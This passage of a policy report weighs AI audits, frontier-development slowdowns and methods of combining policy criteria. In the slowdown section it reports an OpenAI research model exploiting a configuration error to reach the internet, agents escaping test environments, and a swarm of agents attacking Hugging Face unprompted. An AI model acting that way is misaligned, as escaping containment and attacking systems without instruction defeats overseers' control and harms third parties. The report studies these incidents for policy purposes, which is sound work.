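### Do these laws entrench large developers?

Large AI companies sometimes support regulation, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53. Critics suspect that such companies welcome rules they can easily afford and their rivals can't. Requiring every company to pay for a $5 million audit would indeed protect a company earning $50 billion from one earning $50 million.

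This objection is weak against the Illinois audit as written, because small companies don't have to pay for one. The law may put a company at a slight disadvantage as it grows. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales but must pay $5 million for an audit, though that is only about 1 percent of its revenue.

Large developers could also gain indirectly. Business customers may start to demand an audit from every supplier, including those the law exempts. The state laws require frameworks to address "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies have the most influence over those practices. California's working groups on audit standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state must also consult start-ups as appropriate, which may help if start-ups have staff available to take part.

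Companies that can afford audits may also gain an advantage in court. An early version of SB 813 would have protected AI companies from civil lawsuits if a private body had certified their models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Small companies unable to pay for certification would have stayed fully liable. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, so a rich company can still buy some legal protection, but much less than under the early version.

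It makes more sense to judge a law by who pays, who writes the standards and whether small companies can meet them than to assume it is bad because large companies support it or good because they oppose it.

Politicians have mostly supported these laws. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a blog post by the AI software company Airia. California's Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 to 0. These votes help make the laws legitimate, but they don't show how acceptable audits are to the engineers who have to prepare for them or the people who use the models.

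### Verdict on audits and size thresholds

- Effectiveness: Plausible but unproven. Outside checks find problems, and most experts in 2024 expected a stronger kind of audit to work. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, and a company can pass one with a weak framework.
- Efficiency: The cost is probably small for the companies covered, and audits could be worthwhile even if they only slightly reduce the chance of a major disaster. Real invoices and staff hours are missing, as is any measure of what audits add to incident reporting.
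- Acceptability: High among legislators, with some opposition from business. The developer's power to choose its auditor could damage public trust. Surveys of the public and of developers' staff would help.
- Access: Audits don't stop anyone from using a model. Access to protection extends well beyond Illinois, because developers sell the same models across the country, but it is weaker for people affected by smaller developers' models.
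- Equity: The revenue threshold divides the cost fairly between most large and small companies, but also exempts rich laboratories with few sales. Figures on how many capable models fall below the thresholds would show how much protection this costs.

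## Slowing the development of frontier AI

A slowdown postpones the next model, whereas the other measures mostly restrict models that companies have already built or are about to release. This may give researchers time to prevent a catastrophe, but it also postpones whatever good the model would do, and some people who are ill now will die while they wait. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes, which nobody has measured, and on whose losses count.

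### Pauses, coordinated slowdowns and moratoriums

The most limited kind of slowdown is a company's pause after an incident. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

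Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted it to. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei said on November 30 that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining should now start in January instead of November. Smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

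In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or countries agree to limit their pace, ideally with some way to check on each other. A legal moratorium forbids certain work until the law changes or developers meet a condition. Both were still proposals in early December 2026. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that the Future of Life Institute has gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

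### From the July letter to the November proposals

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, so that the option exists if the world needs it. The letter does not call for a pause. Fortune (2026) suggests that the signatories may have chosen their words carefully because of the regulatory climate. The government had by then delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

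The signatories were worried about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown in September. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. His plan has three steps:

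1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits. Two of its provisions would directly slow development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could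 also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait in the meantime. If a company finishes a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait keeps each model out of capability research for about half the time before the next one is finished. A 14-day wait keeps it out for about 8 percent of that time, so the experiment is more a test of the procedure than of the slowdown.

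OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that companies must demonstrate before passing each capability threshold. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons between companies difficult.

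### Whether companies keep to it

A slowdown reduces risk only if companies keep to it, rivals don't catch up, and somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Suppose these conditions have chances of 50, 60 and 70 percent, each given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then about one in five. A slowdown that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if all three held would cut it by about 1 point on average, provided that a failed slowdown does no harm.

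Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies might not keep to a slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose two laboratories each get 5 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and its rival gets 7. Racing gives each laboratory more points in either case, so both race and get 2 instead of 5.

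A law can change that. If a company that races pays a penalty worth 3 points, it gets 4 instead of 7 when its rival slows down, and loses 1 instead of gaining 2 when its rival races. Slowing down is then the better choice in both cases. A law also avoids the risk that a voluntary pact between competitors to slow down could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a pact would be legal, according to UA.News.

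The penalty works only if somebody can detect racing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because good safety research can also make models more capable. Embedded evaluators might tell the difference from the inside, which is a good reason to start with them.

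The 2026 pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not that it would do so for a year. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He also hopes that Anthropic's example will spread. When recruits tell other employers that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he says, those employers become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence also encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are far too low to make up for it. Both effects are plausible, but neither writer measures them.

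### Whether rivals catch up

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This is a serious objection to a purely American slowdown. If the lead is 4 to 7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks, a six-week delay would use up between a fifth and about a third of it. Amodei hopes slowing down could provide "an extra year or two", much longer than that lead.

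His answer is to slow China as well, by keeping export controls on chips, limiting China's remote access to data centres and seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chinese companies may also slow down when American ones do, to the extent that they learn from American models and published methods.

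These replies work well for a delay of a few weeks or months. A delay of a year or more would need either export controls that hold China back or a Chinese slowdown that others can verify. Export controls could also make it harder to reach an agreement on such a slowdown, because China may see them as an attempt to keep it behind.

### Whether anyone uses the time well

Amodei thinks that calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

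OpenAI's pause gives this some support. OpenAI fixed previously unknown flaws that its agents had found and that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to move over 100 more, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Both companies are using the time to fix problems, but a serious flaw that nobody found might matter more than 18,000 minor repairs.

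Slowing development can also add risk. Gan separates state risk, which people face every month that a dangerous model is in use, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower development leaves step risk unchanged but adds state risk, because the same gains take more months. If state risk is half a percentage point a month and step risk totals 10 points, then, ignoring compounding, development carries 19 points of risk over 18 months and 22 over 24 months. Safety work would have to remove more than 3 of those 22 points, about a seventh, for the slower path to be safer.

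### How much risk a delay must remove

Let V be everything people stand to gain from the future, p the chance of losing it at full speed, q the chance of losing it with a delay, and c the share of V that the delay costs. The expected value is (1 − p)V at full speed and (1 − q)V − cV with the delay. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

p − q ≥ c

If a delay gives up 1 percent of the value at stake, it must lower the chance of losing that value by at least one percentage point. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so an optimist who puts that risk at 3 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 50 percent face the same test, though the pessimist will probably expect to pass it more easily. The rule is slightly too strict if the delay takes nothing from people in the cases where they lose everything anyway. The required reduction is then c(1 − q), where c is the share of value given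 up and q is the risk that remains after the delay. It is half a percentage point when c is 1 percent and q is 50 percent.

The size of c depends mostly on how far ahead one looks. If AI's benefits would arrive evenly over 50 years, a one-year delay loses 2 percent of them and a six-week delay loses about 0.2 percent. Over 1,000 years, a one-year delay loses only 0.1 percent. On the 50-year assumption, the hypothetical slowdown that reduces risk by about 1 percentage point on average would justify a delay of about six months.

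### Jones on growth and extinction

The break-even rule treats everything people could lose as a single quantity. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, looks at what they would gain in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simple model, AI makes people richer every year but might also kill everyone, and they have to decide how long to keep using it. They should stop when

u(y) / (y · u′(y)) = g / δ

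where y is a person's consumption, u(y) is the wellbeing it brings, u′(y) is the wellbeing from a little more of it, g is the yearly growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk is 10. If a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, the answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

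| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

People should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction under the first assumption and almost none under the third, even though the technology is the same. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is only 5, and they should never start under any of these assumptions.

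Jones's model also shows what safety research could be worth. If it halved the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, then under the middle assumption people should use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. They would end up three times as rich as at the start, at a total risk of about 5 percent. In the model, much more risk is acceptable if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

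### Bostrom on people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, focuses on the longer lives that superintelligence might make possible. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest case, people have an average of about 40 years left to live. Safe superintelligence might cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy young adult, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. Developing it would then increase their expected lifespan as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

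That calculation compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, so it doesn't show that people should hurry. They could also wait until it is safer. When Bostrom adds safety progress to the model, the best course depends on how fast the risk falls. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so by the break-even rule a year's wait must lower the chance of disaster by roughly that much to save more people than die during the wait. Safety work might easily lower the risk that much at first, but it might not later on.

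Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His argument depends heavily on the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence would give people only ten extra healthy years, they should accept much less risk for it.

### Paying for safety without a delay

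Some recent economic papers examine whether slowing down is the best way to improve safety. Gan models a laboratory that at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The laboratory takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top human experts, and in the main scenario the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

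A regulator then moves some of the customers' computing power into safety research, with relatively more moved in the early months. Customers lose services worth about two months of the laboratory's average output, but capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if it starts at 25. Gan also tested rules that slowed capability research as well, and the best of them lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

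In this model, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research and very little from slowing down. That would be good news for patients, but the figures describe a scenario based on judgments about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities. The result also depends on how a company uses its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of it, cutting that research becomes the cheaper way to fund safety. According to Gan, one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which makes a slowdown look considerably better.

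Gan's survey of related work includes other reasons not to fix a single speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological development can lower total risk if standing still is also dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a speed limit that adapts as a company learns, both by developing models and by waiting. Such a rule seems more sensible than a fixed delay, but it needs a regulator who can tell what the company has learned.

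### Who waits and who is at risk

Waiting most obviously harms patients alive now. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year, a six-week delay in its cure means about 69,000 more deaths. A six-week delay in training won't necessarily delay a cure by six weeks, because laboratory work and clinical trials also take time. But an 80-year-old with heart disease has much more to lose from a long slowdown than a healthy 20-year-old.

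Future people have the opposite interest. A short delay would barely affect them, while extinction would mean that they never live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if all future lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. In his 2026 paper, he reaches a very different answer because he leaves those lives out. Better forecasts won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives count. Ignoring future people entirely seems wrong, but a rule under which no number of dying patients could justify going faster is also hard to accept. If Gan's result holds up, funding safety research without delaying treatments would ease the conflict.

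Workers may gain time to retrain or negotiate, but less than they might expect, because employers could still introduce existing models. Countries behind the frontier share the delay in benefits and the risk of a catastrophe, but have little say in the pace of development. Export controls could also keep them behind after the slowdown ends.

A slowdown can most benefit the firms already ahead. It can preserve their lead over newcomers and save them money, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would make the path to profit clearer to investors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape rules in its own favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors,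 whereas the public is watching the debate over AI. That makes capture less likely but still possible. Much depends on how the law distinguishes frontier companies from others, which Amodei leaves to a regulator.

### What the public, companies and governments want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents an AP-NORC survey, published in October, in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", and that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

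People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular way to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers a September poll that came closer to measuring that support, and reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57 percent said that AI was bad for society and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The October poll is evidence of worry, but worried people may still not want to wait longer for a medical treatment. A better survey would state how long the delay would be and what people might lose because of it.

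The July letter's signatories include people who build AI, among them the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues. Both companies now publicly favour some limits but disagree about enforcement. Anthropic's Amodei wants an agency that can block dangerous models, while OpenAI asks for shared standards and doesn't specify the government's role. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

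The US government opposes a general slowdown, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Yet the government has delayed individual models, including Fable 5, and has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China's interest in a hotline doesn't show that it would accept limits on its own development. To accept them, China would have to trust that American companies were slowing down too, and let outsiders check its own companies.

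### Verdict on slowing frontier development

- Effectiveness: Short pauses have helped OpenAI find and fix security flaws. A long slowdown could prevent far more harm, but only if rivals slow down too and safety research makes real progress. Measurements of how much risk a month of such research removes are missing.
- Efficiency: A delay of a few weeks costs so little of the long-run value that even a small reduction in risk would justify it. A delay of years is much harder to justify if only people alive today count. Moving computing power into safety research may be cheaper than waiting.
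- Acceptability: Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and two leading companies accept some limits. The White House opposes a general slowdown. Polls that mention costs, and a clear Chinese position, are needed.
- Access: Existing models can stay available, but everyone waits longer for better ones. Access to protection would be nearly universal, since a catastrophe could reach people who have never used AI.
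- Equity: Older and seriously ill people bear most of the cost of a long delay, and future generations gain the most from a safer one. Leading firms may gain too. Estimates of which treatments a slowdown would really delay, and for how long, would make the choice between generations less abstract.

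## Ways to combine the criteria into one decision

A safety measure that does well on all five criteria is an easy choice, but few measures do. A stricter age check protects more minors but also turns away more adults, and a longer slowdown in AI development may prevent a catastrophe while patients die waiting for a cure. Decision-makers have four main ways to choose. They can drop options that another option beats on every criterion, reject options that fall below a minimum, add up weighted scores, or lay out the results side by side and discuss them. All four can go wrong, and governments often combine them.

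### Removing dominated options

An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Decision-makers can drop a dominated option without first agreeing on how to weigh the criteria, because nobody has a reason to prefer it. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers come close to being a real example. In the company's own tests, the 2026 design used far less computing power, flagged less ordinary traffic and protected at least as well as they did.

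Eliminating measures that another measure beats on every criterion rarely narrows the choice much. Suppose each of two measures is equally likely to come out ahead on any criterion, independently of the other criteria. With two criteria, one measure beats the other on both half the time. With five, one beats the other on all of them only one time in 16. None of the three ways of stopping scam messages drops out, because the passport rule stops the most campaigns, the banner costs least, and the automatic filter does better than the banner on harm and better than the passport rule on cost.

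Dropping the option that looks worse can also be a mistake. If nobody has measured acceptability, it may be the only option people will tolerate. The better option also has to be feasible, since an illegal measure can't replace a legal one. Some options work well together, so a company that prefers the filter to the banner may still want both.

### Setting minimum thresholds

British officials use thresholds to shorten a long list of options. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising its own proposals, they rate each choice green, amber or red against a set of critical success factors and record their reasons. They reject the red choices and combine the others into a shortlist.

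A threshold that applies to each group separately can protect people whose bad results an average would hide. Suppose a law requires any identity check to admit at least 90 percent of legitimate users in every country. The invented check that turned away only 5 percent of users overall, but 41 percent in poor countries, would fail.

A threshold can rule out an option over a tiny difference. If the limit on false positives is 1 percent, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.9 percent of harmless requests and stops 100 scam campaigns passes, while one that wrongly blocks 1.1 percent and stops 700 fails. Strict limits on several criteria may leave no options. Somebody also has to choose the limit, which is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight. Thresholds therefore work best for things that people don't want to trade away for any gain elsewhere, such as legality or a basic right.

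### Adding weighted scores

Evaluators can also score every option on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the option's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. A good result on one criterion can then make up for a bad one on another, which a threshold doesn't allow.

The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example, a family buying a car may care most about safety, but if all the cars are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose and should get a small weight. Effectiveness should likewise get a small weight in a comparison of four biology filters that all block between 94 and 95 percent of dangerous requests. The guidance recommends swing weighting,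 in which a panel considers how much the gap between the best and worst option matters on each criterion. The gap that matters most gets a weight of 100, one that matters half as much gets 50, and so on.

The guidance also shows how little it can take to change the winner. Its worked example has four options, and these are the two best:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total, first weights | Total, revised weights |
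|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Option C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |
| First weights (%) | 25 | 50 | 10 | 15 | | |
| Revised weights (%) | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | | |

Moving ten percentage points of weight to criterion 2 puts C ahead of A. An earlier table in the same guidance gives C only 40 points on criterion 1. With that score, A would win under both sets of weights, so one disputed score can matter as much as the weights.

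Weighted scores can also miss a good compromise. Suppose a total ban on minors scores 100 for protection and 0 for access, having no rule scores 0 and 100, and a restricted teenage version scores 45 on both. Many people would choose the teenage version, and neither of the others beats it on both criteria. But it gets 45 points under any weights that add up to 100 percent, while one of the extremes always gets at least 50. To let the compromise win, evaluators would have to change the scoring, for example by making the first 45 points on each criterion worth more than the next 45.

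### Cost-benefit analysis and distributional weights

Cost-benefit analysis is a weighted score that uses prices as the weights. Officials estimate every cost and benefit in money, then subtract the costs from the benefits. HM Treasury recommends this method for comparing the options on a shortlist.

An ordinary total counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Distributional weights count it for more if the person is poor:

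w = (R / Y)^μ

where R is a reference income, Y is the income of the group affected, and μ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose a fraud check saves users on the reference income $3 million a year, but also locks out some users who earn a third as much, costing them $750,000. Without weights, the benefits are four times the costs. If μ is 1.0, each dollar the poorer users lose counts as three, so the cost rises to $2.25 million and the check is still worthwhile. If μ is 1.3, the cost is $3.13 million, which exceeds the benefit, and at 1.5 it is $3.9 million. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* adopts 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It uses μ to compare costs in different years, but income weights depend on the same quantity.

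Income weights deal with only part of equity. They miss, for example, a Somali speaker who gets less protection than an English speaker with the same income. The choice of whom to count can matter even more. British appraisals normally include only residents of the United Kingdom and, for regulations, cover about ten years. Those rules would leave out most of the people at risk if they were applied to a slowdown of frontier AI, although officials can agree on a longer period with the Treasury for proposals with very long-term effects.

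Some effects have no sensible price. HM Treasury gives national security as an example and tells officials to count such effects in other units or describe them in words. It also rejects cut-offs based on the ratio of benefits to costs. According to its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, a ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value for money.

### A formula for choosing AI policies

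Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, applied weighted scores to AI policy. They looked at three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each, they had a list of between 16 and 31 possible actions that members of the public had suggested, such as fact-checking every story. A package is any combination of these actions. Its score is

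F = αM − βC + γD

where M is harm mitigation, C is cost, D is public support, and α, β and γ are the weights. The three terms come from different people, and one comes mostly from a language model:

- Harm mitigation: The model read three short stories about the harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. It rewrote each story as if the package had become law, then rated both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude (how many people the harm affects). M is the average improvement, with 65 percent of the weight on severity and 35 percent on magnitude.
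- Cost: The four authors rated the burden each action would place on whoever had to carry it out, from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or major changes). They could also give a 4, for legally or technically impossible. C is the sum of the average ratings.
- Public support: Participants in an earlier study rated each action's priority from 1 to 3 and their agreement with it from 1 to 7. Barnett and colleagues multiplied the two averages, so an action could get up to 21 points. D is the average over the package.

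These quantities have different scales, so the researchers generated 1,000 random packages for each harm and calculated the mean and standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of each quantity. They expressed each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. A package whose total cost is one standard deviation above average scores 1 on cost.

With 31 actions there are over 2 billion possible packages, far too many to test, so Barnett and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. For political manipulation, it starts by scoring 201 random packages. It then picks pairs of packages, favouring those with high scores, and usually swaps some of their actions to make new ones. Each action also has a 3 percent chance of being added or removed. The three best packages carry over unchanged, and the process repeats until the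 scores stop improving. The final package is good but not necessarily the best possible. Each run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

### From one action to eleven

The weights changed the recommended packages dramatically. The figures below are averages over the three harms.

| What the score counts | Actions in the package | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
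| All three, but mostly cost | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| All three, but mostly support | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| All three, but mostly harm | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Harm and cost | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm and support | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

Under equal weights, the only action recommended for political manipulation was for technology companies to be transparent about the data they collect and use. When only harm counted, packages grew to an average of 11 actions because adding more carried no penalty. The three-action packages that took account of both harm and cost reduced severity 95 percent as much as the 11-action ones.

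Some of the larger packages also contained actions that the authors had rated as impossible. One harm-only package against sensationalism had 12 actions, including four they had rated this way. One of the four was a law against using AI to misrepresent facts. They thought a democratic government couldn't punish false news without violating freedom of speech and of the press. They ruled out other actions on technical grounds, such as having social media companies label every AI-generated post, because nobody can reliably detect all of them. When the score left out cost, two-thirds of the runs recommended at least one action they had rated as impossible.

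This happened because the researchers recorded impossibility as a very high cost, so giving cost no weight removed the penalty for impossible actions. They did this deliberately to show why expert judgment matters, and they recommend that real users treat feasibility as a threshold by excluding such actions from the start.

That threshold also needs care, because a single 4 from any of the four authors excluded an action. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly vetoing a workable idea, a panel of four rejects about a third of workable ideas. One of the excluded actions was a government requirement to label any use of AI in journalism, though a narrower version is already law in the EU.

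### What a unit of cost is worth

Two possible actions against political manipulation are strengthening digital literacy in schools and giving social media users more control over their newsfeeds. The school programme has a cost of 3 and a support score of 18.04, while the newsfeed control has a cost of 1.75 and a support score of 14.66. The school programme has more support but a higher cost, so the choice between them depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

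The school programme costs 1.25 units more than newsfeed control and has 3.38 more points of support, or about 2.7 points per extra unit of cost. On cost and support alone, anyone who thinks one unit of cost is worth more than 2.7 points of support should choose newsfeed control, and anyone who thinks it is worth less should choose the school programme.

Barnett and colleagues convert everything to standard deviations before applying equal weights, so equal weights don't make one unit of cost worth one point of support. Suppose total cost has a standard deviation of 4 across the random packages and average support has a standard deviation of 1. A unit of cost is then worth a quarter of a point of support, and the school programme wins easily. Adding some very expensive actions to the list would change this exchange rate, even if nobody's values had changed.

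A third action, transparency by news publishers about their use of AI, beats both of them on these terms. It costs only 1 and scores 18.90 in the full list of actions. A government that could do only one of the three, and cared only about cost and support, should choose it. But a government can do several, so how the formula combines actions also matters.

### Problems with the formula

The formula adds up costs but averages support, which favours small packages. Publisher transparency alone has a cost of 1 and support of 18.90. Adding the school programme raises the cost to 4 and lowers average support to 18.47. The package then scores worse on both, although the public strongly supports both actions. Barnett and colleagues averaged support because they were reasonably concerned that the formula would otherwise reward a package for including everything. But averaging is partly why small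 packages score best under equal weights, so that result doesn't show that one action is enough.

Harm mitigation is the weakest term because it measures how harmful a story seems, not what a law would do. OpenAI's o3-mini both wrote the story of each law's effects and rated it. The researchers reply that a bias towards its own writing would inflate every package's results and so not change the ranking. They also found that two Claude models gave lower ratings overall but similar differences between the original and rewritten stories. Even so, if the model wrongly treats a law as effective, it will overrate every package that contains that law. Labelling AI-generated news, for example, is cheap and had the most public support of any action against sensationalism, but the experiments on labels found that they also reduce belief in true content.

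People also disagreed about the stories. On an earlier set of 234 stories, each rated by six or seven people, agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers therefore had 109 people rate 18 stories on the three harms, or about 36 ratings per story. The model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude. Averages over 36 people are much more stable than averages over six, so the model's ratings probably reflect what a typical rater would think. But a typical rater's opinion of a fictional story is still weak evidence that harm was prevented.

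The authors assigned the cost ratings themselves, agreed only moderately with one another, and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. Their scale also treats three cheap actions as equal to one that needs substantial new funding. It counts only the burden on whoever takes the action, so a policy can look cheap because its cost falls on somebody else. Fact-checking every story is rated 3 for publishers, but a government order that makes publishers and technology companies check facts is rated only 1, because the government merely has to issue it.

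The formula has no separate term for access or equity. One of the actions against political manipulation is requiring "human verification" before people use AI models. If that meant an identity check, the formula would include the cost to companies and how much the raters liked the check, but not how many legitimate users it shut out or where they lived. Public support captures some of the acceptability, but the raters were recruited online and weren't representative of the people who would live under the policy. Barnett and colleagues suggest adding a term for the worst-off group or requiring a minimum benefit for every protected group. A shortfall in the minimum would be harder to offset with gains elsewhere than a low score on another weighted term.

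### Presenting a profile

A profile is a table that shows how each option does on every criterion, without adding up the results. Officials, legislators or a citizens' panel then discuss it. If there is no evidence on a criterion, its cell stays empty, whereas a weighted score needs a number for every criterion. A profile also makes it easier to see when two options with the same total have very different faults.

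But a profile doesn't settle disagreements. A panel may follow its most confident member, and two panels with the same facts may reach opposite decisions without being able to explain why. Whoever draws up the profile also influences the decision by choosing its headings.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that rates AI bills on five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The tool shows each bill's profile as a radar chart and doesn't rank the bills or judge whether they would work. The five goals also aren't criteria for success, because a bill can score high on civil rights by having a lot of text about them and still protect them badly.

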